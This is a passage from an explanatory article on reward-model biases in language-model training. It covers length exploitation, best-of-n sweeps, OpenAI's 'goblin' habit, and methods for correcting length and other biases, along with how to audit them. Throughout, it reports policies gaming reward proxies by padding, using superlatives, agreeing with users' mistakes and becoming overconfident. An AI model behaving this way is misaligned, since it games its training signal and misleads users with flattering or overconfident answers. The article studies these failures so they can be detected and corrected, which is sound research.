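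Some researchers treat the gap between raw and length-controlled win rates as a symptom of length exploitation. *AdaDPO* (2026) compared a DPO variant with standard DPO under 16 combinations of learning rate and β. The variant had a larger margin of length-controlled over raw win rate in 14 of them, and wrote shorter answers on average in 12. The margin also depends on the baseline's length, so it is safest for comparing policies tested against the same baseline with the same judge. A policy can pad its answers and still have a favourable margin if the baseline is even wordier.

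### Rehearsing with best-of-n

A developer can get some warning before training a policy by running a best-of-n sweep. The reference model writes many reviews for each prompt, perhaps 64, and the reward model scores them. The developer then takes the highest-scoring reviews at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 and measures which features become more common as n grows. The smaller values of n need no new samples, because the developer can use random subsets of the same 64 reviews.

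Suppose 10% of the reviews contain a superlative. If superlatives are unrelated to the score, about 10% of the winners will contain one at every n. If reviews with superlatives always outscore the others, their share among the winners rises to 34% at n = 4, 81% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 64. Real results should fall between these extremes, or below 10% if reviews with superlatives tend to score badly.

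Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change:

change in share = n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

Here g is 1 if a review has the feature and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the reference model's reviews that score no higher than that review. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if reviews with the feature tend to have a high Uⁿ⁻¹. When n is large, only the top-ranked reviews have much weight. A feature that is typical of good reviews but absent from the very best therefore becomes more common at first as n grows, then rarer, so a developer should look at the whole curve rather than one value of n.

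The sweep can only partly predict what training will do. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.2 by the formula from Gao and colleagues, while the invented training run above reached 14. Matching that would take about three million reviews per prompt. Best-of-n also selects from reviews that the reference model already writes, so it will miss a habit that develops gradually during training. It can't show whether a habit learned on kettle reviews spreads to other answers either, because it treats each prompt separately.

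#### Does the reward gap predict the drift?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user either stated a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or objected to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

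They then divided the prompts by the direction of this gap and ran a best-of-n sweep with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n increased, the winning responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A different model had written the responses used to measure the gap, so the prediction held for responses from a model it wasn't based on.

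The evidence from actual training is weaker. A version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version, but Shapira and colleagues report this only for the full set of prompts, so it doesn't show that the drift varied with the gap from prompt to prompt. They tested only agreement with mistakes, but the same procedure would work for superlatives. A developer could generate plain and inflated reviews for each set of notes, find the prompts where the inflated ones score higher, and check whether the sweep favours superlatives mainly on those prompts.

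### Tracking 101 features at once

In the more recent *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then judged them against one another, and the results of this tournament became the reward. The model went through the dilemmas twice, which let the researchers compare its early and late answers to the same prompts on 101 features of layout, grammar and tone.

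They also measured how strongly each style feature was associated with higher reward among the eight answers to a prompt. Features more strongly associated with higher reward generally became more common in the policy's writing, with a correlation of 0.61 across the features analysed.

The clearest case was "must", "should" and similar words, which the reward favoured more than any other feature. Their use rose by about one standard deviation, but much of that came from longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, the rise was only 0.26 standard deviations, so it is useful to count these words per 100 words of text as well as per answer.

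The policy also became more direct on other tasks. On everyday advice questions, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, by the model's own scoring. Scoring by a larger Gemma model also showed a drop, but a smaller one. Accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Because the policy's wording became firmer without its judgement improving, the change resembles overconfidence more than exaggeration.

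#### Changes that the reward did not favour

Bullet points and phrases echoing the scholarly persona in the prompt became more common, even though the reward slightly disfavored them.

Length is the more instructive exception. The policy's judgements favoured longer answers, so the researchers had added a penalty that compared each answer's length with the average for its group of eight. With the penalty applied, length had almost no association with reward within a group, but the average answer still grew from 780 words to 1,078.

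De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues explain that this kind of penalty can't detect growth shared by all eight answers. If every answer gets 100 words longer, each stays the same distance from the group's average, so the penalties don't change. The researchers suspect that the growth came partly from the new style, because the rewarded words tended to appear in longer answers. The way the training algorithm averages over tokens may also have contributed.

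The average length of the policy's answers, one column in the kettle log, shows that length was not under control. A developer who looked only at the reward would have concluded the opposite.

The correlation of 0.61 comes from one small model trained once in this configuration, though two variants of the run produced a similar change in style. The study is observational, so a feature may have spread because it accompanied something else that raised the reward. Because the same model served as policy and judge, the results might differ with a separate reward model.

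### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a rewarded verbal habit in a commercial chatbot involves the word "goblin". This case is evidence about word habits in general, not superlatives, because calling a software bug a "little goblin" doesn't exaggerate anything.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and the team moved on.

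With GPT-5.4, the creatures became common enough that users and employees noticed. OpenAI found them concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The personality's instructions, which told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness, partly explained the habit. But the habit was growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The team used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

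#### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet answers also mentioned goblins without them. The team tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This looks like the spillover between prompts that can occur when one network produces every answer. The absolute rates could still be very different, since a tenfold rise might take one condition from 1% of answers to 10% and the other from 0.01% to 0.1%.

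Developers could then reinforce the habit by reusing the model's own output. If they use rewarded answers that mention goblins for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns the habit before its reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

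OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but that model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without the personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

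#### How strong the evidence is

The comparison of answers to the same task is good evidence that the reward favoured answers with creature words, because differences between tasks can't explain the result. It doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the word itself affected the score, but OpenAI reports no such test.

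OpenAI also doesn't report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test of its effect. Its explanation of the spread relies mainly on the two rates rising together. That fits transfer from the Nerdy training well, but another change during training could have raised both. The published figures are all relative, so outsiders can't tell how many answers contained a goblin at any point.

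A log like the one for the kettle reviews would have missed this habit, because nobody would have thought to count mentions of goblins. OpenAI says that no failed evaluation or sudden jump in a training metric pointed to the problem, and that people noticed it by reading the answers. A developer could also compare how often each word appears at different checkpoints and inspect the largest increases. In a review-writer, this might turn up "breathtaking" or "life-changing" before either became common enough for customers to complain.

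## Correcting the biases, and how the pressure can move

OpenAI addressed its goblin problem partly by removing the reward that favoured goblins. A developer whose reward model overrates length can't simply remove the score, because it also reflects most of what the model has learned about quality. The developer has to separate the bias from the judgement of quality in the preference data, the reward model, its scores or the training run. Researchers designed almost all of the methods below for length, so they apply to superlatives mostly by analogy.

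### Adding pairs that separate content from length

Developers can also train a reward model on counterfactual pairs to teach it to separate length from useful content. Some pairs have the same facts at different lengths, such as the plain kettle review and a padded copy, with the plain one marked as chosen. Others have the same length but different facts, such as two 25-word reviews, one of which gives the wrong boiling time. A reward model that relies on length gets the padded pairs wrong and does no better than chance on the equal-length ones, so training pushes it towards judging content.

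Adding too many pairs in which a padded review loses can reverse the length bias. In the earlier example with 100 pairs of kettle reviews, labellers chose the longer review in 40 of the 60 pairs that the reward model couldn't rank by content, which gave longer reviews a bonus of 0.69. If 20 pairs in which a padded review loses are added, longer reviews win 40 pairs and lose 40, and the bonus disappears. If 40 are added, longer reviews win 40 and lose 60, and the best-fitting bonus becomes ln(40/60), or about −0.41, which favours short reviews. Something similar may have happened to the four newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* that did worse when the correct solution was long.

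This arithmetic assumes that the reward model still can't detect padding. If training on the new pairs changes that, the model can score padding lower while still rewarding the useful details that may explain many of those 40 choices.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested this approach as a baseline for their own method, which is described later in this section. They further trained five published reward models on a mixture of ordinary preferences and counterfactual pairs covering length, confidence, sycophancy and other features. On three benchmarks where style tends to conflict with the better answer, average accuracy rose by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 percentage points, though one of the five models got slightly worse on two of the benchmarks. A related procedure called RRM, which builds its extra pairs from the existing data, gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same benchmarks.

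### Separating length inside the reward model

ODIN, a 2024 design, gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, on one shared network. Training fits the sum of the two heads' scores to the labellers' choices, while extra terms in the training objective push one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. The length head is meant to absorb whatever part of the labellers' choices length can explain, so the developer then discards it and trains the policy on the other head.

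Correlation only detects straight-line relationships. Suppose that three reviews of 20, 60 and 100 words get length bonuses of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between length and bonus is zero, but a policy could still gain a point by padding the 20-word review to 60 words.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address this with a method called FiMi-RM, which learns the shape of the bias before removing it:

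1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up whatever length bias the data contains.
2. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's score from the length of the response alone. It never sees the text, so it can only learn how scores vary with length, and it can learn a curve as easily as a line.
3. They continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with a penalty for any correlation between its score and the small network's prediction. The two networks take turns, eight steps at a time, so the small one can keep up as the bias changes.

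The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. If that is typical, a fixed penalty per word will be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones.

They compared the result with an uncorrected reward model, a simple length penalty and ODIN. This is how often each version based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the recorded preferences on a test set:

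| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where the longer answer won | Pairs where the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Overall accuracy barely differs, but the gap between the last two columns shrinks from about 24 points to 8 with FiMi-RM and only to 19 with ODIN.

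Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO. Answers averaged 254 tokens with the uncorrected labels, 244 with ODIN's and 174 with FiMi-RM's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policies had length-controlled win rates of 58.6%, 58.9% and 62.2%, respectively, against the supervised model.

They also tried best-of-8 sampling but left out PPO because it needs a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings. PPO would have been the hardest test, because a policy that keeps generating new answers during training has many more chances to find a remaining weakness than one that learns from a fixed set of pairs.

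### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Post-hoc calibration corrects a reward model's scores without retraining the model, so a developer can apply it to any published reward model. For each response, the method fits a regression to the scores of other responses of similar length, then subtracts the part of that response's score that length predicts.

But responses of similar length usually answer different prompts, which causes the same problem as pooling did in the correlation test. In the earlier example of six answers about kettle lids and descaling, ten extra words lowered the score by 0.2 points within each prompt, but a line fitted to all six answers rises by about 0.19 points per ten words. Subtracting that line from the scores nearly doubles the penalty for ten extra words, to 0.39 points, even though the reward model already favoured short answers. Fitting the regression only to answers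 of similar length helps if each prompt has its own range of lengths, as here, but in real data the ranges overlap.

The calibration correction passed the pooled check in *One Bias After Another* but failed the within-prompt check. *Reward Bias Substitution* followed up by using calibrated scores for best-of-n selection with five reward models. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and rose above it in two others. GSM8K accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in one case.

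### Penalising length during training

The simplest correction during training is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every word. This penalty can favor superlatives over facts, which usually take more words to state.

Suppose the reward model has both faults from the earlier kettle example, adding 0.1 points per word and 1.5 points per superlative. The policy can write one of three reviews, and the reference model writes each of them a third of the time:

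- A: "Boils a litre in three minutes. The lid is stiff." It has 10 words and a true quality of 3.
- D: Review A written out four times. It has 40 words and a true quality of 1.
- S: "Best kettle ever!" It has 3 words and a true quality of 0.

Here are the scores after the penalty, and what the optimal policy writes at β = 1:

| Penalty per word | Scores of A, D and S | Share of A | Share of D | Share of S | Mean true quality |
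|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0, 5.0, 1.8 | 26% | 71% | 3% | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 3.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 2.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.0, −11.0, 0.6 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 1.06 |

A penalty of 0.1 exactly cancels the length bias and improves quality a good deal, but S becomes more than five times as common. The length bias had added a full point to A and only 0.3 to S, which partly offset the bonus for superlatives.

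At a penalty of 0.4, A loses four points for its two facts and S loses only 1.2 for its boast, so S, the useless review, now scores higher. S overtakes A at a penalty of about 0.31. A developer who watched only the average length would see it fall from 31 words to 12 and then to 5, and might think the stronger penalty was working even better.

#### Rescaling the reward instead

Under a subtracted penalty, a policy can always gain by writing less, even if the shorter answer is worse. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried several penalty strengths of this kind, and each time the answers quickly became shorter and the task reward deteriorated. Their alternative, called GR3, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

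new reward = R / (1 + α · length / mean length)

R is the original reward, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The mean length is taken over the group of answers the policy has just written to the same prompt, so the allowance is larger for prompts that call for long answers.

Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to A, 0.9 to D and 0.3 to S. The three reviews average about 18 words, and with α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, the new rewards are 0.67, 0.52 and 0.28. The padded review now scores lower than the plain one. S gains almost nothing from being short, because the factor never exceeds 1, so its reward can't rise above 0.3.

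They chose α during a short trial at the start of training, aiming for the strongest setting at which an average-length answer with the group's highest reward would still almost always count as better than average. At α = 1, answers became much shorter but improved less.

Their chat experiments used GRPO, prompts from Arena and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on two automatic benchmarks:

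| | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GR3 raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in answer length. Plain GRPO doubled the length and reached 90.6, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 while the answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. GR3 raised the score to 44.1, and the answers grew only to 859 tokens.

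This is the strongest result for any correction covered here. However, GR3 can't detect growth in length shared by the whole group, and neither can the penalty that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used. This evidently did little harm in the GR3 runs, where length rose at first and then fell.

Multiplying the reward by a length factor also protects quality less than it seems to. Li and colleagues argue that length matters little when rewards are low, because the factor then changes them only slightly. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If every answer to a prompt earns the same poor reward of 0.1, the multiplied rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes those differences count as much as if every answer had earned the same high reward.

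GR3 doesn't correct any other bias either. If the reward model overrated "Best kettle ever!" and gave it 0.8, the same as the factual review A, the rescaled rewards would be 0.76 for "Best kettle ever!" and 0.67 for A.

### When the right length depends on the request

One objection to all these methods is that some requests call for longer answers than others. Zhao and colleagues concede that people may really prefer some extra length, in which case a reward unrelated to length is the wrong target.

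One response is to vary the correction with the request. ALBM, a 2025 method, adds a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the weighting of the reward accordingly. It could keep most of the credit for length when a user asks for step-by-step instructions, and remove that credit when a user asks for a one-line caption. This should be hard for a policy to exploit directly, because the policy writes only the answer, not the prompt.

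ALBM still depends on judging correctly how much detail a request needs, and two readers of the same prompt might disagree about that. It is also one of five methods for which *Reward Bias Substitution* found evidence that true quality fell in at least one setting.

### A length penalty that made a chatbot overconfident

The kettle example suggests that removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which this seems to have happened. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the same Skywork reward model as the GR3 study, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four runs of 600 steps each for λ = 0, 4 and 8.

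| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | no change | no change |

TriviaQA consists of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice. The third row gives the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence didn't help tell them apart. After training with the penalty, the model was more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were correct.

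In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage.

A plausible explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" because they take up words. Reward models also tend to favour confident wording, as the tests with hedged answers showed. This explanation fits the 4-point rise in confidence, on a 100-point scale, better than the 15-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen for some other reason, such as the shorter answers leaving out steps that had helped the model find the answer. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

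A length penalty could also increase flattery, because agreeing takes fewer words than explaining why someone is wrong. Flattery did not change significantly in these runs, but the same researchers also examined 14,375 replies by eight chatbots to people on Reddit whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the chatbot and the prompt.

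The study involves a small model, one reward model and one main training set-up, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The researchers did not count superlatives, so it also doesn't show that a length penalty makes them more common. The rise in stated confidence is evidence of overconfidence, not exaggeration. So far, the only example of a length penalty producing superlatives is the kettle one, which uses invented numbers.

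#### Four outcomes that can look the same

The paper sorts corrections by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original reward. It considers whether true quality changed, and whether any spurious feature changed apart from the one the developer was trying to correct:

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
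|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

In the kettle table, the penalty of 0.1 is a contaminated success, because quality rose but superlatives became more common. The penalty of 0.4 is bias substitution. The paper also classes the TriviaQA result as bias substitution, using factual accuracy as a proxy for true quality.

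According to the paper's central theorem, no score computed on an audit set can always distinguish between successful correction, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text in the set.

The kettle reviews show why. Suppose the developer again uses the penalty of 0.4, but with a different reference model that writes S only once in a thousand reviews and splits the rest evenly between A and D. The penalty now raises mean quality from 1.54 to 2.99, because the policy still almost never writes S. With the original reference model, the same penalty lowered mean quality from 1.49 to 1.06. An audit set of A, D and S would give the same results in both cases, because the texts, their scores before and after the correction, and their true qualities don't change. The audit doesn't measure how likely the policy is to write each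 text.

The proof does this for all four outcomes. It constructs a case with one audit set, one reward model, one correction and one value of β, then varies only the reference model, and each of four reference models leads to a different outcome. Several conditions apply:

- Each policy is the exact optimum of the reward minus the KL penalty, which real training only approximates.
- The audit set doesn't consist of the reference model's own output. Most benchmarks for reward models meet this condition.
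- The constructed case is a simple one, with linear rewards and normally distributed features. One such case is enough to prove that audit scores can fail, but it gives no idea of how often they do.

Many audits also miss changes in the scale of the scores, because they check only which of two texts scores higher. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving β does. Corrections usually change the scale as well as the order, so a developer may strengthen the optimisation without noticing.

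There is some practical evidence that audit scores can mislead. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 comparison in which the reward model that scored highest on a standard benchmark produced the weakest policy under PPO.

#### Measuring what the policy writes

The remedy is to measure several features in the outputs of policies optimised before and after the correction. A second theorem shows that true quality and the average level of each spurious feature are enough to identify the outcome. The result is modest because the paper defines the outcomes in terms of those same quantities. In practice, a developer also needs a substitute for true quality, such as factual accuracy or careful human ratings.

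The researchers recommend testing the corrected reward with best-of-n or a short training run, and reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. They also advise repeating the test with a second reference model from a different family and reporting how much the scale of the scores changed. For a review-writing chatbot, it would make sense to also report the number of superlatives and the share of claims that the notes support.

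Even a good result covers only the measured features. The test also compares averages, so it would miss a policy whose reviews exaggerated much more about kettles and less about toasters by the same amount.

#### What 30 published corrections report

The researchers then checked 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough information to show that its correction had worked without moving the bias elsewhere.

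There is evidence that true quality fell in at least one setting for five of the works, including Singhal and colleagues' study. For two of the five, the evidence comes from the researchers' own re-tests. One is *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with this paper. Its method still improved quality for four of five reward models. Another 12 works measured the optimised policy and found an improvement, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's true quality changed.

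This isn't evidence that the 25 other corrections failed, and some may have worked as intended. But none of the 30 works measured the optimised policy's confidence, so a length correction could easily have made policies more confident without anyone noticing.

### Choosing among several corrections

If correcting one bias can strengthen another, a developer might do better to correct several at once. Liu and colleagues propose a method for this, BiasReducer, that doesn't require retraining the reward model. It handles seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Exaggeration isn't on the list, though exclamation marks and confidence are closely related to it.

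The method changes only the last step of the reward model, where it multiplies its internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers h, by a list of weights w to get the score. For each feature, the researchers find the direction C in which h tends to move when the feature increases. They learn this partly from natural differences, such as word counts, and partly from rewrites that add or remove the feature. They then weaken the score's dependence on that direction:

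new w = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

At λ = 0 the score is unchanged, and at λ = 1 movement along C no longer affects it. For each feature, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two percentage points.

For a new dataset, the program ranks the seven corrections by how strongly the scores vary with each feature and by how much each correction would change the scores. The ranking doesn't require data on which answers people preferred. One version applies only the top-ranked correction, and another combines up to four.

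The combined version raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on the three benchmarks, averaged over five reward models. It did better on average than RRM and the counterfactual pairs. The largest gain came on 1,000 Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer with no more formatting than the other. Accuracy there rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still only about chance. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on those pairs, so they can't be used to detect overcorrection.

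All three benchmarks are audit sets, so by the standard of *Reward Bias Substitution* they can't establish that the corrections worked. But Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO, using one of the reward models before and after correction, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results:

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
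| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies wrote shorter, less verbose and less sycophantic answers with the corrected reward than with the original. Quality improved for Qwen and stayed the same for Llama. These results are much closer to the recommended evidence than benchmark accuracy alone, because they cover several features of the answers and base models from two families.

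The main gap is that these results don't report confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment, even though BiasReducer has a correction for it. Quality is also measured by one chatbot's ratings rather than by a count of correct answers. If that chatbot rates confident prose higher, a policy that had become overconfident could score better. Finally, the policies were trained against only one of the five reward models, RM-Mistral-7B. It had gained the most from the correction on two of the three benchmarks, so policies trained against the other reward models might improve less.
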